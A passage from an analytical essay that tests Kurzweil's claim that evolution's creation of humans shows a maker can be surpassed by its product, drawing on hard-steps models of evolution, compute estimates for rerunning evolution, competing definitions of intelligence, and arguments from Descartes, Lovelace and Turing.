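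This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed. It weakens premise (a) in its amended form, since we could exist even if evolving intelligence took enormous luck. Shulman and Bostrom give a more extreme example, where only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. Even then, a large enough universe would contain observers who could ask how easily intelligence had evolved.

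Philosophers disagree about whether our existence tells us so little. The even odds follow from the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some suitable kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. If we also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, we should take our existence as a reason to favour theories on which there are many observers. The easy universe in the example has 500,000 times as many civilizations, so the odds become 500,000 to 1 in its favour, as they did for the astronomer.

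The Self-Indication Assumption would save the argument for AI, but it also implies conclusions that are hard to believe. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard, even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as easy intelligence. They must also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, as long as they gave that idea any probability above zero to begin with. A principle that settles such questions almost regardless of the evidence is a weak basis for a forecast about engineering.

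### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Without the Self-Indication Assumption, one needs evidence that could not have come from the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom find some in abilities that evolved more than once. Our own ancestors must have evolved whatever intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here, but our existence didn't depend on other animals evolving it too.

They illustrate the reasoning with echolocation, which human evolution did not require. Suppose it exists either on every planet with observers like us or on one in a hundred, and the two theories seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth then makes the first theory a hundred times as likely as the second.

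The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the great apes in some tests. So once simple nervous systems existed, evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce memory, complex learning and tool use.

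However, all these animals descend from the same worm, and what they inherited from it could have been a rare accident. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Nerve cells might likewise contain some improbable feature that made later brains possible. An octopus's way of thinking also might not extend to human level, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards anything else.

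No other surviving lineage has evolved human-level intelligence. That could mean the last stretch of its evolution was hard, or that the first species to get there prevents others from following. Humans took over the role of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction, so we would probably have no rivals in either case. The animal evidence therefore supports premise (b) mainly for the stretch from worm-level to crow-level intelligence.

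### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival suggests we were very lucky. Humans appeared after roughly four billion years of evolution, and the Earth has perhaps another billion before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable for complex life. The life of a star and the pace of evolution depend on different processes, so it would be a coincidence if evolution typically took about as long to produce intelligence as a star like the Sun lasts. If it usually needed far less time, we should expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually needs far more, and that intelligent beings appear only on the few planets where they happen to evolve in time.

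In his model, intelligence requires a few hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose that a planet remains habitable for 5.2 billion years, and that there are four steps with an average waiting time of 52 billion years each. The chance that a single step would occur within the planet's lifetime is about one in ten. For all four to occur in the right order, the chance is approximately

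(1/10)⁴ ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1 in 240,000.

If each step takes ten times as long on average, success becomes ten thousand times rarer, about one planet in 2.4 billion.

The Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a simple formula for when the steps occur on the lucky planets. If there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time t, the expected time of step number m is

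m × t ÷ (n + 1).

In the example, the four steps occur on average after 1.04, 2.08, 3.12 and 4.16 billion years, which leaves about a billion years at the end. This fits the Earth well. The timing can suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were, because the formula doesn't contain the average waiting time. The steps would be just as evenly spaced if each normally took 52 trillion years.

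An example by the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, makes this less surprising. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about successful attempts. In one, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and nobody could tell from such times which lock was the hardest.

Carter originally assumed the Earth would be habitable for ten billion years, and settled on one or two hard steps. Later estimates of five or six billion years allow for three to six steps. Watson now prefers two or three, because some steps had to take effect before the next could begin. Microbes that produce oxygen, for example, existed for perhaps half a billion years before much oxygen built up in the air. If such delays add up to 1.5 billion years, fewer hard steps are needed to explain why we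 came so late.

Watson's best candidates for hard steps are photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. Engineers don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell nucleus, so intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe even if intelligence is fairly easy to build. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would count directly against premise (b). Watson suspects there was one, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. But Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that there was almost certainly at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

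### What the dates can and cannot tell

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They used the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming that the average waiting time for each transition could be anything from the few minutes a fast bacterium needs to divide up to ten billion billion years, with every power of ten in between equally likely. They then used the dates to update these probabilities, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which all four transitions happened.

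| Chance that all four transitions occur while a planet like Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Between 1 in 10¹² and 1 in 100 | 21% | 1.4% |
| Between 1 in 10²⁴ and 1 in 10¹² | 32% | 9.6% |
| Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | 29% | 89% |

There are around 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so if the last row is right, we are probably alone in it. The dates matter to this calculation because they rule out short waiting times. If the transitions usually took a few million years, they would have happened much earlier than they did.

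The dates don't show whether the waiting times are long or absurdly long, though, so the 89 per cent depends heavily on the range of waiting times that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed at the start. If no transition could take longer than ten billion years on average, there would be an even chance that intelligence evolves on more than one such planet in a hundred. They consider such a limit unrealistically tight because we know so little about these transitions. That is a fair defence of the range, but it also means the result mostly reflects our ignorance of biology. They acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse the result.

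Finding a second, independent origin of any of the four transitions would change the estimate for that transition. Multicellular life, which biologists might once have put on such a list, seems to have arisen more than forty times.

### Waiting for oxygen

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps at all. Geologists can offer several reasons why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, although Carter had said it was hard to think of one. The best known is a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements on Earth, people can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of the present amount. The atmosphere reached such levels for good only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the planet's history so far. Open fires need nearly 88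 per cent of the present level.

On this view, humans came late because the conditions for them came late, not because evolution spent four billion years failing at a difficult search. If that is right, Kurzweil treats waiting time as evidence of evolution's stupidity in step 3. Dividing 400 million years, instead of four billion, by humanity's 10,000 gives a ratio of 40,000, a tenth of the original figure.

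The strongest evidence for hard steps is that the proposed ones seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. Some innovations may have arisen repeatedly in lineages that died out without leaving recognizable fossils. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for instance, acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly think that this kind of partnership had begun only once. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from doing the same. Early microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

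Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires oxygen to build up reliably on other planets, and if its build-up on Earth was a lucky accident, intelligence would still depend on luck, but in geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their calculation in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast transitions more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still lay on chances below 1 in 10¹².

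Telescopes may eventually help to decide who is right. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets, whereas Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find any with the signature of a biosphere like ours. Either result, however, would be stronger evidence about photosynthesis than about brains.

### The computation needed to rerun evolution

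If engineers wanted to produce intelligence by repeating evolution in a computer, they would have to simulate a very large number of animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost by counting nerve cells. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons, and assume that evolution needed this many for a billion years. (Humans barely affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.)

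The computation needed per neuron depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knows. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so their figures give the following totals.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified models of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
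| Many separate compartments in each neuron | about 10 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom calculate that to finish in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure agrees with the table, but their inputs give about 10³⁴ for the lower one, a thousand times more than they printed. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. They assumed that speeds would increase tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, another century would bring the fastest supercomputer to about 10³¹, which is still below the corrected lower figure.

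Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI). Epoch AI explains in a summary that she treated computing power as the main bottleneck and used it to forecast when such AI might arrive. One of her six yardsticks, which Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt reviewed in 2023, was the total computation that all animals performed during evolution. Her central figure for it was about 10⁴¹ operations, close to the figure in the first row of the table.

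Developers now seldom publish how much computation they use for training. Outside estimates for Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, among the highest public figures for any system. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times larger, and the last row of the table is larger by a factor of nearly 10²⁵. Even if the biggest training runs have since grown tenfold, Cotra's figure is still 20 trillion times larger. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world now consumes in more than 150 million years.

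Engineers would not have to copy evolution so faithfully. They could select for intelligence directly, discard mutations already known to be lethal, and test a simulated animal without running its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure within reach of existing computers, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far out of reach.

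The computation required could also be much higher than any of these estimates, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues about Cotra's estimate. Counting neurons leaves out the animals' environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. Evolution may also have been lucky. If brains like ours evolve on only one planet in a million, a programmer should expect to repeat the entire simulation about a million times, which raises the total from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷.

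These obstacles apply to repeating evolution, and AI developers have mostly taken a different route. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Systems such as Grok 4 acquired many abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach, with less than a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary estimate. But they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and much of the computation they didn't need had already taken place in the brains of the writers and their ancestors.

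## What counts as a creator, and what counts as being surpassed

Engineers at xAI built Grok 4, but millions of other people wrote the text it learned from. Both groups could be called its creators, and it could surpass one without surpassing the other. Kurzweil doesn't define creating or exceeding an intelligence. Step 5 of his argument, that a made intelligence has already exceeded its maker, is trivially true on some readings of these words and unsupported on others.

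### Four senses of "create"

A maker can cause something to exist, design it, train it, or supply what it learns from. Designing something means working out beforehand how it will function. Training something means rewarding or correcting its behavior until it performs well, and the trainer needn't know how it does so.

| Maker and product | Causes it to exist | Designs how it works | Trains it | Supplies what it learns from |
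|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | yes | no | partly | partly |
| Teacher and pupil | no | no | yes | partly |
| Breeder and racehorse | yes, by choosing its parents | no | seldom | hardly |
| Programmer and hand-written chess program | yes | yes | no | nothing, since it doesn't learn |
| Developer and language model | yes | only the network and the training method | yes | mostly other people's writing |
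| Evolution and humans | yes | no | only in that selection keeps what works | no |

Children often outdo their parents. Carl Friedrich Gauss's mother could barely read, and he became one of the greatest mathematicians in history. Nobody finds this paradoxical, because parents can produce a brain without knowing how to build one. If "create" means only "cause to exist", step 5 is true, but any parent of a genius proves it as well as evolution does, so Kurzweil would not need steps 1 to 4.

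If "create" means "design", evolution doesn't count as a creator, since natural selection doesn't plan. The clearest case of design in the table is the chess program, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, denies that such programs have any intelligence. He considers an engineer who solves one kind of puzzle and writes the solution as a program. He concludes that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's", and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. On his view, a chess program that wins every game against its author surpasses the author only at chess.

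Another reason the racehorse is a poor precedent is that wild horses could outrun people before anyone bred them. Breeders have only made horses faster than their ancestors. A product surpasses its maker in the sense that matters here only if the making gave it the advantage.

Of the things AI developers do, training is the most like evolution. Selection keeps the variants that leave more offspring, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Neither process requires anyone to specify how the resulting ability works. Chollet places systems on a range from those whose makers wrote in everything the system knows to those that get almost everything from data, and he notes that people and animals combine a good deal of both. Language models are much nearer the data end than hand-written chess programs are.

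Even so, the two kinds of training differ. Developers decide what counts as success, while natural selection has no aim. Language models also learn from the writing of humans, who already have the abilities in question, whereas our ancestors had no writing from an earlier intelligent species. This makes the developers' task easier than evolution's, but it raises a doubt about whether something that learns from human writing can go beyond it, and evolution can't settle that doubt.

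In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly lists some possible minds, including one that can create a greater mind but isn't self-aware enough to imagine it, and one that can imagine a greater mind but can't create it. If evolution counts as a mind at all, it is of the first kind. People have been of the second kind for as long as they have written about superhuman machines, and Kurzweil expects them to become able to do both. His precedent is evolution, which had neither plan nor understanding, but he wants to draw a conclusion about people, who have some of each. That difference may well help people, as Chalmers argued, but it makes step 5 an argument from analogy rather than a second case of something that has already happened.

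### The part and the whole

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that technological evolution grew out of biological evolution and is "a continuation of" it. In *The Singularity* (2001), a talk published by the website Edge, he says that the merger of human and machine intelligence is the cutting edge of evolution on this planet. But if technology is part of evolution, vaccines and aircraft are among evolution's achievements, and people can't have achieved more than evolution, because whatever they achieve also counts as evolution's achievement.

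Kurzweil rates intelligence by speed, and a part can be faster than the whole. Suppose that genes and people have each achieved one unit, genes in 4.2 billion years and people in the last 10,000. Evolution in the broad sense, which includes both, has then achieved two units in 4.2 billion years, and the human part has run 210,000 times as fast as the average. But a runner whose last lap is her fastest has sped up rather than beaten herself. On this reading, "humans beat evolution" means that evolution has accelerated, which Kurzweil already claims in his law of accelerating returns. Since the claim no longer compares a maker with something it made, step 5 becomes part of step 6.

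Kurzweil could avoid this by using "evolution" in steps 1 to 5 only for the natural selection of genes. He could then consistently say that technology continues evolution and has outpaced its genetic stage, just as a daughter can continue the family line and beat her father at chess. But step 6 would have less support, because if genes and technology are different enough for one to outpace the other, the first four billion years are weaker evidence of what technology will do next, and he has to base his forecast on the history of technology alone.

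### Faster, better or broader

A machine could surpass a person by working faster, doing better work, or doing more kinds of things. A machine that thought exactly like a good lawyer but a thousand times as fast would do a year of continuous work in under nine hours, but it would not necessarily find an argument that the lawyer could never have found. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Kurzweil's step 2 doesn't allow for this difference because it divides achievement by time, so a slow genius and a fast but ordinary thinker count as equals if their quotients match.

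In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) give Kurzweil some support on speed. They point out that solving a problem eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions could be enough. But they also think that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and they define intelligence as learning as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard, the relevant measure is how long a system takes to get good at something new, and output per year is a rough substitute for it.

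Most comparisons also cover several tasks, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| Task | Person | Machine | Weight for an accountant | Weight for a nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up long columns of figures | 20 | 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Recalling tax rules | 40 | 90 | 40% | 10% |
| Calming an upset child | 80 | 40 | 10% | 40% |
| Putting away toys | 90 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
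| **Average, accountant's weights** | **41** | **81** | | |
| **Average, nursery's weights** | **74** | **39** | | |
| **Average, equal weights** | **57.5** | **60** | | |

For the accountant's purposes, the machine has surpassed the person by a wide margin, but the person is far ahead for the nursery's. Giving every task equal weight doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the result still depends on how we divide up the tasks. If we split the last row into picking toys up and sorting them, with the same scores for each, the person moves ahead by 64 to 50. The units also matter. If we scored arithmetic in sums per second, the machine's score would be in the billions and would outweigh all the others.

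The ranking stops depending on the weights only when one side is ahead on every task. For four tasks, the machine's overall lead is

w₁(m₁ − p₁) + w₂(m₂ − p₂) + w₃(m₃ − p₃) + w₄(m₄ − p₄),

where each w is a weight and m and p are the scores of the machine and the person. If all four differences are positive, so is the total, whatever the weights. If even one is negative, somebody who cares enough about that task can reverse the result.

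"Every task" has to mean every task that someone has a reason to care about, not every conceivable one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note, so any sensible player soon says yes every time. But unknown to the players, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no at that point and live. One can invent a similar game to favour any behaviour, so no machine or person could beat everyone else at every possible task.

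### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), it follows from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts an uncertain world and tries to collect as much reward from it as possible. The formal version adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

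intelligence = sum over all environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expects 10, although a polynomial exists that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

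Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that collects a tenth of the reward in the simple one scores about a hundred times as much as an agent that collects all the reward in the complicated one and nothing elsewhere. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, very low. They rank it below a crude program that only records which actions have paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

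On this definition, a machine surpasses people when its total is higher. Either one total is higher or they are equal, but nobody can work out which, because no program can calculate K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a person would score. Much of the brain is specialized for processing sights and sounds, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

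The weights aren't fully neutral, because K depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an odd enough language gives any computable agent a score close to the maximum, though Legg and Hutter had expected the effect to be small for any reasonable language. The problem of the accountant and the nursery therefore returns, but a language that odd would be hard to defend.

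Chollet thinks that any measure of skill alone is open to a kind of cheating. A developer can "buy" skill by writing knowledge into a system or by giving it unlimited practice. He imagines a simple table that stores past situations and looks up the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, and it would still be helpless at anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out several refinements, the credit for mastering a task is

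D ÷ (P + E),

where D is how far the task goes beyond what the system has met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed. The result is an average over many tasks.

OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, about 4,500 times what a professional could play in ten years without sleeping. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet credits it with skill but not intelligence. To surpass people by his definition of intelligence, a machine would have to learn tasks that were new to it and its developers, from less knowledge and experience than people need.

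This definition comes closest to what step 5 requires, because it subtracts whatever the maker put in. Kurzweil might not welcome its consequences for the comparison with evolution, though. Evolution gives people a good deal of useful knowledge about objects, space and other people at birth, and Chollet's formula counts that knowledge against them in P. But the definition also gives step 3 a better basis than elapsed time, since evolution needed an enormous number of trials.

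Some people will find the definition too narrow. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt faster and still make mistakes that any adult would avoid. If we measure intelligence by learning, the child may already have surpassed its parents, even though few people would give it an adult's responsibilities.

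In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that does much better than people in virtually all domains of interest, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. "Virtually" allows for a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes contrived games like the one with the $10 notes. Because the lead has to be large, a machine could be slightly better than people at everything without being a superintelligence.

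| Has this machine surpassed people? | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-written program that beats every chess champion | no | no | no |
| A system far better than people at nearly everything, which needed a thousand times as much practice for each task | yes, if it also copes with unfamiliar environments | no | yes |
| A beginner that knows no more than a baby but learns any task with half the practice a person needs | probably | yes | not until it has learned |

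Kurzweil doesn't say in his argument which of these he means. His step 2 is about achievement, which is closest to Bostrom's standard, and his forecast that machines will overtake people is also easiest to read by that standard.

### Kelly's objection to a single scale

Kelly thinks that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions. If there were a single scale, he argues, we should be able to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence, and we can't. Squirrels remember where they have hidden several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly accepts that machines already exceed people in some dimensions and will exceed them in many more, but he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Similarly, he says, machines as a class can outdo any athlete in strength and speed, but after two hundred years of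 industry no single machine can do everything an average human body does.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes the comparison meaningless. A center fielder in baseball needs to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every professional center fielder is better than the blogger at all of these, so every one of them is a better center fielder, and nobody needs a formula that converts throwing into running to see this. The weights in the table don't matter when one side is better on every dimension.

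Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs unranked. Kelly's animals are examples, and so are a person and a squirrel if remembering acorns is on the list. His examples show that a complete ranking of minds is probably impossible, but a claim that machines will exceed people in every domain doesn't require one.

A reader commented under the post that we know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. That is true, so any claim about "every domain" is only as good as its list of domains. If somebody adds a skill missing from the list, the machine has to be tested on that too. The claim is still meaningful, and evidence can count against it.

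Kelly gives a separate engineering argument for his prediction that no single machine will do everything better. He says one can't optimize every dimension at once, so a general tool always loses to specialized ones. But a machine could lose to specialized machines and still beat human beings, whose brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through a birth canal. A large enough data centre could also house thousands of specialized programs and pass each problem to the right one. Kelly might object that this would be many entities, but that would make little difference to someone competing with the data centre.

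His list of possible minds also creates a difficulty for him, because it includes a mind that can create "a greater mind" and several variations on this. "Greater" has no meaning if minds can't be compared at all.

CITP's blogger does concede that if intelligence has many dimensions, machines will probably pass people gradually, in one dimension after another. This matters for step 6 because a forecast of the year in which machines overtake us then depends on whether "overtake" means in the first domain, most of them or the last.

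### Who is being surpassed

Machines might also surpass one person, a team, or humanity as a whole. Step 4 compares evolution with humanity, including the knowledge people have pooled over many generations. If the same thing is to happen again, machines should also be compared with humanity, so a program that outperforms one engineer falls far short of what step 5 requires.

Comparing a machine with the whole human race instead of one person could move the date by decades. In the 2001 talk, Kurzweil puts a single human brain at about 20 million billion calculations per second and counts ten billion brains in the human race. A machine whose speed doubles every year would take another 33 years to go from matching one brain to matching ten billion. But people's abilities don't simply add up, since ten billion people can't all work on the same proof.

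It is harder to judge whether humanity has been surpassed if its tools count as part of it. The website of the book *Plato and the Nerd* says that machines have clearly exceeded people at remembering, organizing and retrieving information, and gives the author's smartphone as an example. It also cites Marshall McLuhan's description of technology as an extension of people. On that view, the phone has improved its owner's memory rather than surpassed it.

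If humanity is counted together with all its tools, it includes the machine that is supposed to surpass it, so it can't be surpassed. People who own the machine can get done anything it can do alone, simply by leaving it to work. This is true by definition, however able the machine is, so it shouldn't reassure anybody. Two other comparisons are more informative. One is between the machine and people who have every tool except that machine and others like it. The other is between the machine working alone and the machine working with people, which shows how much the people add. Once they add nothing, it would be odd to say that humanity is still ahead because it owns the machine.

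Kurzweil moves between these standards. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he expects machine intelligence to "soar past" human intelligence and also expects the two to merge. In his 2001 essay he calls our civilization "already a human-machine civilization" and says that nonbiological minds will derive from biological design, so our civilization will remain human. These statements are compatible if unenhanced people are surpassed by a civilization that includes their descendants and machines. But then the maker has outgrown its former self, which is different from being surpassed by something it made. This has the same part-and-whole problem as the contest with evolution.

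### Recognizing a greater intelligence

John Brockman, the editor of Edge, once asked the dolphin researcher John Lilly how he could say that dolphins are more intelligent than people. "How can we know more than we do know?" he asked, and who would know it except us? Brockman tells the story in his introduction to Kurzweil's talk, where Kurzweil asks the same question about machines. He answers that people who choose to stay purely biological mostly won't notice. They will see machines that look after all their needs, which will take a tiny fraction of the machines' thinking.

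Recognizing a good answer often takes less intelligence than finding it, contrary to what the question implies. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding these factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes. NP is the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

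Games are easy to judge too. A beginner who loses to two grandmasters can't tell from those games which is stronger, but can find out by watching them play each other. In the same way, people could rank machines that were all far more capable than they are.

A correct answer doesn't prove intelligence, because a machine may have found it by trying every possibility or, like the survivor of the $10 game, by luck. A long record of success on varied and unfamiliar problems is much better evidence. Some answers can't be checked quickly. If a machine recommended a constitution that would keep a country peaceful for two centuries, it might take two centuries to confirm that, and excellent advice could look foolish in the meantime.

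People also tend to overlook intelligence that doesn't resemble their own. Chollet mentions the camouflage of octopuses, which is complex and highly adaptable but strikes few people as intelligent because we do nothing similar. Dolphins are hard to test because, as Legg and Hutter note, researchers can't tell an animal what they want it to do. They have to reward it until it catches on, and a failure may only mean that it misunderstood the task. Lilly could not ask a dolphin to factor a 21-digit number, but anyone can type that request into a computer.

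## Whether a maker can make something abler than itself

Step 5 of Kurzweil's argument is that a made intelligence has already exceeded its maker and that this can happen again. This step would fail if nothing could make something abler than itself. Philosophers, mathematicians and programmers have proposed several principles to that effect, but none of them rules out a machine abler than the people who design or train it. Information theory does, however, limit what a machine can find out by calculation alone.

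### As much in the cause as in the effect

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argues that a total cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because otherwise part of the effect would have come from nothing. A stone, for example, can only come from something that already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes uses this principle to argue that God exists. He finds in himself the idea of an infinitely perfect being and concludes that only such a being could have put it there.

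The principle doesn't rule out step 5, though it seems to if we replace "reality" with "intelligence". Descartes' scale of reality has very few levels. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its properties, such as its shape or its thoughts. Skill at chess is a property, so any chess player, however bad, has more reality than any amount of skill. The principle therefore allows a beginner to build a champion.

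The principle is false for abilities in general. The Roman poet Horace offered to teach poetry while writing none himself, and compared himself to a whetstone, which sharpens steel but can't cut. Cranes lift loads that their builders can't. A defender could say that intelligence differs from sharpness and strength, but would then need a separate argument about intelligence.

Descartes' first critics objected to his principle that a cause must be at least as perfect as its effect. The sun, rain and earth aren't alive, they said, yet they produce plants and (as people then believed) flies. Descartes answered that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or if they do, the sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. This answer protects the principle from every counterexample but also makes it useless against Kurzweil. The total cause of a strong chess program includes the rules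 of chess, the computer and billions of calculations, as well as the programmer. Even if the program can't exceed all of these together, the principle doesn't rule out its exceeding the programmer alone.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* includes a longer extract, which shows that she thought the machine's job was to make available what people already knew. She also expected it to influence science indirectly, because preparing mathematics for the machine would show many subjects in a new light.

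Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew and had no evidence they could learn. But Babbage's Analytical Engine may have been able to learn anyway, because with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could have imitated any other digital machine. So if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have too.

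Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted, or from well-known principles. This is a good reply, since a standard strict enough to exclude everything a machine might discover would also exclude most human discoveries. He answers the complaint that machines never take us by surprise by saying that they surprise him frequently, mostly because he calculates in a hurry. This proves less, since a machine that played random chess moves would surprise its opponent in every game but lose nearly all of them.

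Turing is more helpful in explaining why people find the objection convincing. He says they assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, so they see no value in working those consequences out. One of his own programs shows the mistake, though he describes it for a different purpose. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict a new answer by studying earlier ones. His instructions determined every answer, but he would have had to work through the program himself to know what the answers were.

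### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and cited the game of checkers, or draughts, as evidence. He was answering people who had dismissed Samuel Butler's warnings about machines by insisting that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it.

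A simple checkers program looks at the positions it could move to and gives each one a score,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

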